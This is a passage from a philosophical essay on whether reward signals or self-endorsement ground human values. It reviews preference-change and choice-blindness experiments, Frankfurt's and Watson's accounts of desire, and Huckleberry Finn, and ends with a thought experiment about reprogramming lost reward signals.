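More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that this method can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something that the first rating missed. Suppose a woman ranks a print of a harbour seventh out of fifteen and a print of a garden ninth, but then chooses the garden. She probably liked it more than her ranking suggested. When she ranks the prints again, the garden is likely to move up because the new ranking is another measurement of the same preference.

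They show how far this can mislead with a study in which four-year-olds chose between three equally rated stickers, A, B and C. Children who had picked A over B then chose between B and C, and only 37 per cent took B. The researchers compared this with 50 per cent and concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. But if a child has stable preferences, A beats B in three possible orders: ABC, ACB and CAB. C beats B in two of them, so we should expect only about a third of the children to take B even if choosing had no effect on them.

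Chen and Risen tested their objection on 80 students, who ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh and ninth prints before the second ranking, and the others chose afterwards. Among those who chose first, the two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who chose afterwards, the prints moved apart by 1.75 places, even though the students had not yet chosen between them. The difference of 0.45 places between the groups was not statistically significant. However, an experiment of this size would usually miss a difference that small, about 0.15 standard deviations, so the result does not rule out a small real effect.

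Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof, but *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi) showed that it is incorrect as stated. Their experimental result doesn't depend on the proof, and later researchers have mostly accepted that they need a comparison group who choose last. *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021) lists five studies that used such a group and still found more spreading when people chose first. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues estimated the average effect in studies with such a group at about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change preferences, though by much less than Brehm's method suggests.

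It is less clear that people's beliefs about themselves cause the change. In Lee and Holyoak's main experiment, 57 people rated 100 snacks for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition, chose between pairs of them, and rated them again. Even the nutrition ratings moved in favour of the snacks they had chosen. In further experiments, ratings shifted in the same general way when people made no choice and only did a task such as judging how similar two snacks were. Lee and Holyoak infer that thinking about the options helps people judge more precisely how much each one is worth to them. If so, someone who prefers crisps after choosing them may do so because she thought harder about them, without concluding anything about what kind of person she is.

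Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*. Thirty people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64 per cent of the time. The researchers predicted the choices better when they assumed that each choice raised the value of the chosen snack and lowered that of the rejected snack by an average of 18 cents.

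To answer Chen and Risen's objection, the researchers ran the same calculation with the choices in reverse order. If the snacks had fixed values that the original prices had measured badly, the order would not matter, but the calculation worked better with the choices in their original order. People were also more likely to repeat a choice when the same pair came back soon. Another set of data showed no advantage for the original order, perhaps because participants there kept switching between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

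According to Zylberberg and colleagues, the drift may come from a person's state of mind. Seeing chips can make someone notice that she wants something salty, which also affects her next few choices. Their model of this process reproduced the main results without assuming that people infer anything about themselves. The free-choice experiments therefore show that preferences shift as people choose, but they are weak evidence that people's beliefs about themselves cause the shift.

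### Choices that people never made

A better test gives people a false belief about what they chose. Sharot and her colleagues (2010) told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick one anyway. No destinations appeared, so participants' existing preferences could not guide them. They still rated a destination more highly after they believed they had chosen it, but not when a computer had chosen for them. In 2012 the same group reported that when people could see the holidays they were choosing between, their choices still affected their ratings two and a half to three years later.

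Choice blindness goes further, because people defend an option they rejected. In the original 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed the switch, they explained why they preferred the face in front of them, sometimes mentioning features that the face they had chosen did not have.

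Johansson and his colleagues (2013) then tested whether this affected later preferences. After the switches, participants chose between the same pairs again and rated each face. They chose the originally rejected faces more often and found them more attractive. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this. Participants' original choices showed that they preferred the other faces, so a more accurate second measurement should have moved the ratings toward the faces they had first chosen.

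In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of the answers that 140 people had given in a political survey, so that a participant who opposed a policy appeared to support it. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Their opinions moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

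These studies are the best experimental evidence for the self-endorsed view, because the belief came first and was false. But giving arguments may itself change people's opinions. Someone who thinks up three good reasons for a fuel tax might be persuaded by them even if she knew she had never held that opinion.

### Arguing for the other side

A second classic method in cognitive dissonance research is called induced compliance. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on deliberately dull tasks, then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who received $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35, while those who received $20 rated them at −0.05. Festinger argued that $1 was too little to justify the lie, so students eased their discomfort by deciding that they had enjoyed the tasks. Bem argued that a student who praised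 the tasks for $1 would infer, as an onlooker might, that she must have meant it.

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse. They might ask students to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, stress to half of them that this was voluntary, and instruct the rest to do it. Festinger and Bem would both expect the volunteers' opinions to change more. Festinger would say that students who were instructed to write have an excuse for their inconsistency, and Bem would say that they can't infer anything about their beliefs from the essay.

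Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based the test on a 1983 experiment that reported a very large effect, 2.40 standard deviations, with only 10 people in each group. Of their 4,898 participants, 1,891 wrote an essay against their own view after hearing that it was their choice, 1,725 were instructed to write one, and 1,282 chose to write about something neutral. Among people who wrote against their own view, opinions did not differ significantly between those who had a choice and those who were instructed. But those who had a choice ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote the neutral essay.

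This suggests that writing the arguments changed people's minds, whether or not they thought they had volunteered. That is evidence against both the self-perception and dissonance explanations, at least for this method. It also makes the political experiment harder to interpret, because the people whose opinions changed most there had also produced arguments. This doubt applies less to Johansson's results with faces, though participants often explained those choices too.

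*When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a reply to critics, argues that much of the dissonance literature has small samples and other weaknesses. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* responds to the failed replication with evidence from outside the laboratory, including military conscription and fraternity hazing. Those settings require greater sacrifices than writing an essay does, but people there also encounter new friends, punishments and praise, so it is harder to isolate the effect of what they believe about themselves.

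### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

People can also form consistent preferences from an arbitrary starting point. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which product they preferred even though they had little idea what either was worth to them.

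Uncertainty about the products can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared with an experience that people had just had. In another experiment, 53 students heard an unpleasant, high-pitched sound and answered a hypothetical question about whether they would listen again for 10 cents or, in other groups, for $1. They then bid against each other for the chance to be paid to listen. The question affected their average bids for sounds of every length:

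| Length of sound | Average bid after the 10-cent question | Average bid after the $1 question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $0.24 | $0.47 |
| 30 seconds | $0.38 | $1.32 |
| 60 seconds | $0.67 | $2.11 |

Within each column the bids make sense, because people want more money for a longer sound. Someone who saw only one column might think it showed how much the students really disliked the noise. The two sets of bids did not converge over nine rounds. In another experiment, with 44 students, the first sum mentioned had more influence than later ones, even when it concerned a different sound. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people try to keep their later answers consistent with their first.

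This resembles the way Karim interprets his past and then acts to match. But the experiments also suggest that people can become consistent about a price without coming to dislike the noise any more or less. When 90 students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk was off, the sum they had first considered didn't affect where they ranked it. Nor did it significantly affect whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vice. A similar question changed how many seconds of noise people would endure to avoid a drink of vinegar and Gatorade, so the effect isn't confined to money. The effect may be weaker than it first seemed, though, because Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a considerably smaller one when they repeated one of the noise experiments in 2014.

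### From snacks to lifelong values

Most of these experiments concern snacks, faces, holidays or opinions about tuition fees, and most last an hour or a few weeks. Participants often had no firm preference to begin with, which is when Bem expected people to infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Nobody has shown that a false record could make a lifelong pacifist care about military glory, or make a father stop caring about his children. Some participants noticed the switched photographs or corrected the altered answers, so people can resist such evidence, and they presumably resist it most when it concerns the things they care about most.

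On the other hand, lifelong values may begin when a person has no firm preference. Karim had no view about the river when he moved to the town. A slight push at that stage could matter a lot if it leads him to spend the next ten years among people who test water, since each year he would see more evidence that he is that kind of person. The experiments support the first step. They don't show that the effects accumulate, and most such pushes may fade or cancel out. To find out, researchers would have to give people a slight push about an unfamiliar cause, follow them for years, and record what they gave up for it.

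Preferring something is also different from valuing it for its own sake. A participant may rate a face more highly without caring about it. Her opinion on fuel taxes is closer to a value, but she might support them only because she wants clean air. None of the experiments shows whether participants gained a new value or a new belief about how to promote something they already valued.

### Do self-beliefs work by changing what is rewarding?

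A defender of the reward-grounded view can accept that people's beliefs about themselves change what they care about, and argue that these beliefs do so by making some acts feel rewarding. Once Karim thinks of himself as someone who protects the river, a clean bank may please him more than it did before, and walking past a bottle may bother him. His brain then learns from these signals. On this view, the belief explains why he began to find protecting the river rewarding, but he values protecting it because of the reward.

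Several findings fit this reply. McDougle's experiment with unfamiliar images showed that a goal can change what the brain treats as rewarding. In Zylberberg and colleagues' data, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex matched the revised values of the snacks better than the prices people had originally stated. In *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018) asked 44 people in one study and 106 in another to write essays against their own views. Those who felt more positive about having written the essay changed their views more in its favour. This is only a correlation, so people may have felt better because they had come to agree with what they wrote.

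This is the same dispute as the one over Ines's honesty. One side can say that Karim's belief about himself determines which acts he finds rewarding, and the other can say that he accepted the belief only because accepting it was rewarding. Each side can respond by pointing to an earlier belief or reward, so examining how the value arose is unlikely to settle which one it rests on.

A more useful experiment would vary the belief and the reward separately. Researchers could recruit people with no particular interest in bats and let them choose small tasks for various wildlife charities. They would then show half the participants a false record of having repeatedly chosen the bats, and the other half a false record favouring another animal. Everyone would do the same amount of work for the bats, but within each half, some people would get sociable, interesting work and the rest would get dull,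 thankless work. Months later, a stranger with no apparent connection to the study would ask them all to give up a Saturday for the bats, with no pay and nobody watching.

The crucial group would be people who believed they had favoured the bats but found the work unrewarding. If they were no more willing to help than people with neither the belief nor the reward, that would support the view that beliefs about ourselves affect what we value only through reward. If they were more willing, and as willing after a year as after a month, the belief would seem to sustain their concern by itself.

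It is hard to be sure that the work was unrewarding. Someone who thinks of herself as a friend of bats may feel proud while she counts droppings in a cold attic, and that pride could trigger a reward signal. The researchers would therefore need to measure her brain's response during the work, and to study people in whom neither the work nor the thought of having done it produced any sign of reward. Brain scans are too crude to rule out a faint signal. Even if her concern for bats outlasted every signal they could detect, we would learn only what sustained the value. Her caring might still consist of something other than the belief, which the belief had kept in place.

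## When reward and endorsement disagree, which shows what a person values?

People whose rewards and endorsements conflict at the same moment offer another way to compare the two views. Oskar, for example, feels a thrill whenever he hurts someone, but he thinks cruelty is vile, so he keeps his most wounding remarks to himself and stays away from people he could easily bully. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's first essay raised a case like this and asked to what extent hurting people is one of the man's values.

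### Three addicts

The best-known argument for siding with Oskar's endorsement is in Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do something or not to do it. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave a drug, to learn what craving is like, without wanting to take it. More often, people want a particular desire to move them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

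Harry Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts with the same physical addiction, which none of them can resist. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, but always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving began to fade, he would try to bring it back.

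According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict makes the desire to refrain his own by wanting it to move him, so he can meaningfully call the craving a force other than himself. The willing addict makes the craving his own in the same way, and he takes the drug freely even though he could not have stopped.

Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility. Sripada (2017) explains in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that both addicts lack control over what they do, but they differ in whether their actions express who they are. David Lewis later applied a similar idea directly to values in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), where he argued that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this view, Oskar does not value cruelty, because he would rather not want to hurt anyone.

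Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts may have different reward signals, so they don't show that people can have different values when their reward signals are the same. Frankfurt stipulates only that the addiction has the same physical basis in both. The willing addict is pleased with himself, and this could bring him rewards that the unwilling addict never gets.

### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority. It is itself a desire, so it only adds one more competing desire to a conflict. Oskar might not care whether his wish to be free of cruelty prevails, just as the wanton addict doesn't care whether his craving does. If he needs a third-order desire to give the second-order one authority, he may need a fourth to give the third authority, and so on.

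Frankfurt anticipated this objection in 1971, answering that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary, since refusing to form higher-order desires does not explain why the desire at which someone stops should represent him. Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), which *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) cites as a development of his earlier idea. There he compared making a decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column twice can reasonably stop if she is confident that a third attempt would give the same total.

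This is a better answer, but her confidence matters only because the column has a correct total. Oskar is confident that more reflection would not change his mind, but it is less clear what he could be correct about. If he is correct that cruelty is bad, then his judgement gives the commitment its authority, and the order of his desires is irrelevant. If he only feels settled, that feeling may be another effect of reward.

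Watson thinks a person's judgement shows what he values. He defines a person's values as the principles and aims that the person would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as making up a good and defensible life. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. Watson also thinks that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires should move them, and that their second-order desires follow from the answer.

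Watson contrasts two men who give up sex. One has decided a celibate life would suit him best but admits he is losing something. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing by resisting them. Oskar could resemble either man. If he thinks he loses something worth having each time he holds back a cruel remark, then he places some value on cruelty and more on kindness. If he sees no loss, he doesn't value cruelty at all, however strong the thrill. The reader who raised the case suggested that hurting people might still be a value that "trades off against other values", but on Watson's view this is true only if Oskar sees a loss.

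Watson does not think people hold every value they claim. If a supposed value never inclined someone to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that he did not hold it. Watson adds that people cannot step back from all their values at once, because they need some of them to criticise the others. This ends the regress, but it shows only that Oskar must judge from some point of view, not that his judgements are a better guide than his feelings to what he cares about.

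### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, because he sees Jim as someone else's property and Sunday school has taught him that people who help a runaway go to hell. But as *Being true to your true self* (2015) recounts, he can't stop thinking about Jim's company and kindness. With trembling hands he declares, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell," and keeps Jim's secret.

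Huck's considered judgement favours returning slaves to their owners, but few readers believe that this is what he values. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call his behaviour inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, as a smoker does when she lights up after resolving to quit. Huck's case is the inverse because he does the right thing by acting against a mistaken judgement. They argue that praise and blame should depend on the whole self, meaning how deep the motives behind an action lie and how little they conflict with the person's other deep beliefs and desires. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* places Arpaly and Schroeder among several philosophers who think that a motive can show what someone truly cares about even if she doesn't endorse it.

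What a person notices can be evidence of what they care about. Metapsychology's review of Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* repeats the book's example that someone who cares about a clean house is more likely to see the dust on the windowsill. Similarly, Huck keeps remembering what Jim has done for him, even though he is trying to persuade himself to betray Jim.

Watson's partial reply is that some moral convictions are only left over from a person's upbringing and are not values. A man whose parents taught him that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving his wife while seeing no reason to stay. Perhaps Huck's belief about runaways is like this guilt. But the husband has thought about his marriage and reached a different judgement, whereas Huck never concludes that slavery is wrong and thinks he is choosing to do wrong.

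Huck's declaration is less of a problem for Frankfurt, who says that a second-order volition is only a preference and need not have anything to do with morality. Huck could therefore want his friendship to guide what he does while believing it will send him to hell. An earlier chapter is harder for Frankfurt to explain. Huck sets out to give Jim away, finds that he can't when two men question him, and blames himself for being weak. He disapproves of the feeling that protects Jim, yet it still seems to show that he cares about his friend.

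The review also raises the objection that Huck might be unable to help himself, which would make his kindness more like a compulsion than a value. But Huck's feeling differs from a typical compulsion because it responds to Jim's situation. A man who washes his hands compulsively keeps washing after they are clean, whereas Huck would presumably feel no need to lie for Jim if Jim were already free.

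Oskar and Huck each have a strong feeling that their moral judgement condemns, but most people would say that Huck's feeling shows what he values and Oskar's doesn't. This may be partly because people approve of Huck's feeling and disapprove of Oskar's. Suppose a boy from an abolitionist family believes he should help a runaway slave, but he tells the slave's owner where the runaway is hiding because the owner has always been kind to him. We would probably say that the boy cared about the owner and failed to live up to his values, not that he had finally acted on them, even though he followed his feelings over his judgement, as Huck did.

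In Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, a reaction can be a deep part of someone whether or not they approve of it. If Oskar's thrill is isolated, it reveals little about him. If it also affects which films he enjoys, which jokes he remembers and which people he finds interesting, it is a deep part of him. Its conflict with his equally deep horror of cruelty wouldn't change this, just as Huck's kindness is part of him despite conflicting with his upbringing. Oskar may have to admit that his attraction to cruelty is his own, and that his refusal to act on it is too.

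### Masha's categories

Both sides so far look for a person's values in her feelings or judgements. Aronowitz argues that they can also lie in how a person divides up the possibilities when she makes a choice. Her example is Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish home and later became an atheist. Masha's beliefs, feelings and choices are now secular, but she still counts days from sunset when she makes plans, treats the Sabbath as separate from the rest of the week, and decides on lunch by asking herself, "Meat or dairy?" If she asked "Spicy or mild?" instead, she might choose a different lunch.

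Aronowitz compares people with an artificial agent that navigates hedge mazes. A designer first decides what to reward, such as a quick escape, and then chooses the simplest map that works for that goal. An agent that trims the hedges needs to know their height, while one that only has to get out needs just a floor plan. An observer could guess an agent's goal from its map, but the reward would already determine anything the map showed about the agent's values.

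People's categories have other sources. Aronowitz cites a 2018 experiment in which participants watched videos and pressed a key to mark the start of each new event. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a change of direction as a new event, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe movement. Masha's categories come from values she used to hold, and can't be explained by her present rewards. Aronowitz concludes that these categories are part of what Masha values now, so she is ambivalent about religious law. She could resolve the ambivalence by changing her categories or by returning to some of her old commitments.

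Aronowitz says she found no study testing whether old values survive in people's categories. Even if they do, a trace of a former value is not necessarily a value. Someone who moves from Ohio to Paris may keep thinking in Fahrenheit for years without caring about Fahrenheit. Watson's question about loss would help tell the two apart. If Masha stopped asking "Meat or dairy?" and felt no loss, it would be hard to argue that she had still valued the distinction.

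The argument works better for another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, who says he cares about birds. When he chooses windows for his flat, he picks double glazing, which is slightly safer for birds on average. He knows a visible coating would protect them much more, but he never thinks of sorting the windows by whether they have one. If he regularly overlooks the distinctions that matter to birds, he seems to care about birds less than he believes, much as a man who never notices dust probably doesn't care much about a clean house.

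However, we can't tell what a person values from their categories alone. Oskar may sort the people at a party by how easily he could hurt them. A bully would do this to choose a victim, but Oskar does it to know whom to avoid, and a good nurse might do it to know who needs help.

### Why an urge can feel alien

Byrnes explains the unwilling addict's sense of a foreign force without giving any desire special authority. Thoughts about oneself have their own positive or negative valence, so "hurting him" can seem good while "myself hurting him" seems bad. People experience such a mismatch as an urge from outside themselves, which psychologists call ego-dystonic. When the thought of oneself pursuing something is also attractive, people say "I want this" and regard the desire as their own.

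What a person does then depends on which aspect of the situation he attends to. In Byrnes's simplified model, the valence of a thought is roughly the average of the valences of its parts, weighted by attention. Suppose that Oskar thinks of a cruel remark. To use invented numbers, the other man's hurt expression has a valence of 4 for him, and the idea of being someone who would say such a thing has a valence of −6. If the expression takes up 80 per cent of his attention, the total is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2, and he is likely to speak. If he divides his attention equally, the total is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, and he keeps quiet. In this model, Oskar could behave differently on two evenings without any change in what he finds appealing.

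Frankfurt would say that Oskar identifies with one of his desires and withdraws from the other. On Byrnes's account, two thoughts with opposite valences compete, and Oskar's sense of withdrawing is just how his negative thought about himself feels. This explains why the urge seems alien to Oskar, but it doesn't settle whether it is. The Huck who blames himself for weakness also feels something working against him, and that something is his concern for Jim.

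### The drug rush

Wentworth and Lorell expect someone who feels a drug rush to blame the drug for distorting her reward signal, not to conclude that her values have changed. Byrnes objects that this gives too much credit to her reasoning. Other people feel the same rush and say the drug is wonderful and they want more of it. He thinks the reactions differ because the first person dislikes the idea of herself pursuing the drug and the others don't. In his view, she is expressing that dislike when she calls the signal faulty.

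He gives the example of an allergy pill that makes someone increasingly sleepy. At first she complains that the pill is interfering with her work, but an hour later she decides that the work and her New Year's resolutions can wait because she wants to go to bed. She knows the whole time what the pill is doing, yet at some point she stops treating the tiredness as interference and starts treating it as what she wants.

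Wentworth and Lorell replied that their theory already allows for this. The brain's model of the world includes a model of the self, so if a drug and the thought of oneself pursuing the drug bring different rewards, the brain will estimate a different value for each. This is consistent with the mixed feelings, but it doesn't explain why the dislike should count as evidence about someone's values while the rush counts as a fault.

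Still, having a motive for a belief does not make the belief false. A man who hates what his bathroom scales show has a motive to call them broken, but they may be broken, and he can check by weighing a bag of flour. There seems to be no similar test for the craving in Frankfurt's example of the willing and unwilling addicts. Both could know exactly the same facts about what the drug does to the brain, and only the unwilling addict would dismiss the craving, so the facts can't be his whole reason for dismissing it. Wentworth and Lorell could say that the two men's brains start from different assumptions about which signals to trust, but Byrnes would ask whether those assumptions are anything more than likes and dislikes.

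When the reader raised the case of the sadist, Lorell explained the thrill away, as the diner did with disgust at ant larvae. If Oskar knows that he has an inborn reaction that makes cruelty rewarding, the thrill is only weak evidence that he values cruelty. But if he also has an inborn reaction that makes other people's happiness rewarding, the warmth he feels when he helps someone is likewise weak evidence that he values kindness. Explaining away therefore gives no reason to discount the cruelty and keep the kindness, unless he already has other evidence about which one he values.

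### Is endorsement itself a product of reward?

On Byrnes's account, Oskar's disgust at himself comes largely from inborn social drives, including the reward of approval, so in different company he might have felt proud. Byrnes mentions a mafioso who is proud of being immoral and who worked out what his circle admires in much the same way that other people work out what is right. Byrnes also doesn't expect reflection to lead everyone to the same values. Once someone comes to like a way of thinking, such as trusting her gut, it affects how she judges everything afterwards, so even one person's reflections may never settle.

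If this is right, defenders of the self-endorsed view have to give up the idea that endorsement is a standard independent of reward. Endorsement may still have authority, because judgments learned through reward can be correct, as when a child who learns arithmetic for gold stars gets her sums right.

Byrnes's claim also creates a problem for the reward-grounded view. If both the thrill and the disgust come from reward, we can't tell from Oskar's rewards which of them expresses his values. If we added them up, he would value cruelty as soon as the thrill outweighed the disgust, even if he would gladly take a pill to remove the thrill permanently. The willing addict, by contrast, would refuse a pill that removed his craving. The best reply is probably that rewards from thoughts about oneself deserve extra weight because they affect so many decisions over a lifetime. That is reasonable, but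 anyone who gives this reply concedes that what a person thinks of her own desires helps to determine which rewards count.

The self-endorsed view has to concede that people can care deeply about something without endorsing it, as Huck does when he disowns a feeling that shows what he cares about. Endorsement alone is also insufficient for valuing something. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley, 2013) describes a theory that requires both feeling and endorsement, so believing that something is worthwhile is not enough. On this theory, a person values something when they have a lasting and partly emotional attitude towards it, such as love, see that attitude as part of who they are and want to be, and let it guide their decisions.

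Oskar does not value cruelty by this standard, because he doesn't want to be someone who enjoys it. But Huck, while he is ashamed of his weakness, does not value his friendship with Jim either. A defender of the standard could say that Huck cares about Jim but has not yet come to value their friendship, which may be a fair use of the word "value". In that case, Huck keeps Jim safe from the two men looking for runaways because of what he cares about, not what he values.

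## If all your reward signals vanished and you could program new ones, would your values survive?

Huck and Oskar both have working reward systems, so the force of their judgements may depend entirely on reward. We would have to take reward away to find out whether beliefs and endorsement can sustain a value by themselves. A reader of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* described a case without reward in the comments, and one of the essay's authors replied.

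In the reader's thought experiment, your brain loses all its reward signals. You sink into something like depression, and nothing excites or disgusts you any more. But you have a controller that can write reward signals back into your brain. Suppose this happens to Ines, the biologist who reported her own mistake. With some effort, she could roughly recreate her excitement at solving a problem and her disgust at the thought of eating insects. She could also give herself responses she has never had. The reader asked what someone in her position would do and what they should do.

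### The exchange

The reader's intuition was that life would not become pointless for someone who lost her reward signals and could program new ones. If that is right, reward signals can't be the only source of values. Values could outlast them, just as a fictional character could live on after every copy of the books was lost.

The author replied that if Ines knew the loss was coming, her present values would give her a reason to arrange some pressure on her future self to restore the old rewards. Her brain would supply some of this pressure anyway, because everyday planning draws on stored estimates, which would remain "at least for a time" after the rewards stopped. Her friends would also encourage her to restore them, since they would prefer her to have roughly ordinary responses. She might later decide to change some of the restored rewards, but the author treated that as a separate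 question. The author said that a mind that was never human and never had any values or rewards, by contrast, would have no particular reason to choose one set of rewards over another if it received the same controller.

The reader agreed that Ines would probably restore much of her old reward stream, but thought this reversed Wentworth and Lorell's theory that her rewards determine what she values, since her values would now determine her rewards. People already do this on a small scale when they try to make something they value more rewarding, as when someone who hates running but believes in exercise arranges to run with a friend. The reader thought Ines would keep her values because her beliefs about them would remain and she would not immediately stop acting on them. If she can have values without reward signals, then someone who understood every part of her reward system would still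 not know everything about her values.

The author disagreed and gave the example of a small messaging app that stores users' messages in a database and keeps copies in a faster but less stable cache. One day the database is empty, so the owner refills it from the cache. Software engineers would still call the database the source of truth, because refills are rare. Similarly, Ines might use her stored estimates to refill her reward stream in an emergency, but in general the reward stream would still determine what she values.

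### What would make a restoration correct?

The comparison exposes a gap in the reader's argument. The owner can restore an original from a copy even though everything in the copy came from that original. Similarly, if Ines's brain built its estimates from past rewards, she can use those estimates to rebuild her rewards without having any other source of values. The comparison therefore supports the claim that her values came from reward.

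It is less convincing on whether reward still determines her values after the loss. Suppose a user typed "Meet at six", and the database stored it correctly but the cache changed it to "Meet at five". After the database is refilled from the cache, the two agree, but both are wrong because the user typed "six". The database was authoritative only because it normally recorded what users typed accurately. Similarly, Ines can restore her rewards correctly or incorrectly only if there is something they should match, as the database should match the typed message.

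A defender of the reward-grounded view can say that Ines's old reward signals determine which new ones are correct, because it is still a fact that the old ones occurred. A correct restoration would then reproduce the whole pattern, including rewards that Ines disliked having. If she used to feel pleasure whenever a rival lost a grant, she should program that back in too. On de Font-Reaulx's view, the new signals are correct if they match basic value, the hidden quantity that the mind aims at. A perfect copy of her old rewards could be wrong, because it would restore the signal that made doughnuts seem better than lentils. On the self-endorsed view, Ines makes no mistake if she leaves out the pleasure in her rival's failures, since she never approved of it.

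Later editing is also hard to treat as a separate question. If Ines restores everything first, the pleasure in her rival's failures starts training her again before she deletes it, and she may come to want to keep it. If she leaves it out from the start, only her stored estimates and her beliefs affect the decision. The messaging app's owner doesn't face this choice, because the owner shouldn't be improving the users' messages.

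The comparison weakens further if the loss lasts. Suppose the database stays empty for a year while users keep writing messages to the cache. For that year, the cache is the only source of truth. Suppose also that Ines gets to know an elderly neighbour during her own year without rewards and decides that he matters to her. She has never had a reward signal involving him. Wentworth and Lorell could say that he matters to her only as an instance of friendship, which she already valued. But if she comes to care about him in particular, she has acquired a value that did not come through her reward signals.

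*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay mainly about artificial agents, gives a different account, in which reward shapes how a network thinks and does not express how good anything is. If human values work this way, Ines keeps hers when the signals vanish because they are already part of how her brain works, and the controller is just a new tool for shaping it. But her brain might change once the old signals are gone, and her values might change with it.

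### How long would stored estimates last?

The answer depends on what Ines has lost. If her brain can no longer compute prediction errors, its estimates stay as they were. If it still computes them but registers no reward, each disappointment lowers an estimate. The author's phrase "at least for a time" suggests the second kind of loss.

Suppose finishing an analysis has a stored value of 1 for Ines, the learning rate is 0.1, and nothing of value comes afterwards. Each unrewarded analysis then removes a tenth of what is left, so after n of them the estimate is 0.9ⁿ. The estimate for opening the data file, which leads to a finished analysis, also starts at 1. It falls more slowly, because it depends on the estimate for finishing, which at first is still high. If γ is 1, the figures are:

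| Unrewarded experiences | Estimate for finishing an analysis | Estimate for opening the data file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 44 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Ines would therefore go on starting analyses for some time after finishing them had lost most of its appeal.

The table counts experiences, not days. If Ines finishes an analysis every week and is tempted to hide a mistake once a year, 22 analyses take about five months and 22 temptations take 22 years. The things she did most often would lose their stored value first, unless her brain generalised from one disappointment to everything else.

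This could make a late restoration badly wrong. Suppose research had a stored value of 1 and singing in a choir had 0.5. After 22 unrewarding days of research and 4 unrewarding rehearsals, the estimates are 0.10 and 0.33. If Ines copied her new rewards from these figures, singing would be more than three times as rewarding as research, though it used to be half as rewarding. She could spot the error if she still believed that research mattered more to her. A defender of the reward-grounded view can treat this belief as another backup of her old rewards, which here is more accurate than the estimates.

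Whether Ines still wants anything in the meantime depends on which reward theory of desire is right. On Pober's version, a desire is an expectation of reward, so her desires weaken as her estimates of reward fall. On Arpaly and Schroeder's version, she wants something for its own sake only if representing it would contribute to a reward signal. If the loss has destroyed that connection, she stopped wanting honesty for its own sake on the first day, and she keeps correcting her papers only because of predictions that are no longer true.

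### Would her beliefs fade too?

Ines also believes that she values research, and an unrewarding day does not automatically weaken that belief by a tenth. She may forget the belief, but otherwise she should give it up only if she gets evidence against it. Whether an unrewarding day is evidence depends on what she knows about why the day was unrewarding.

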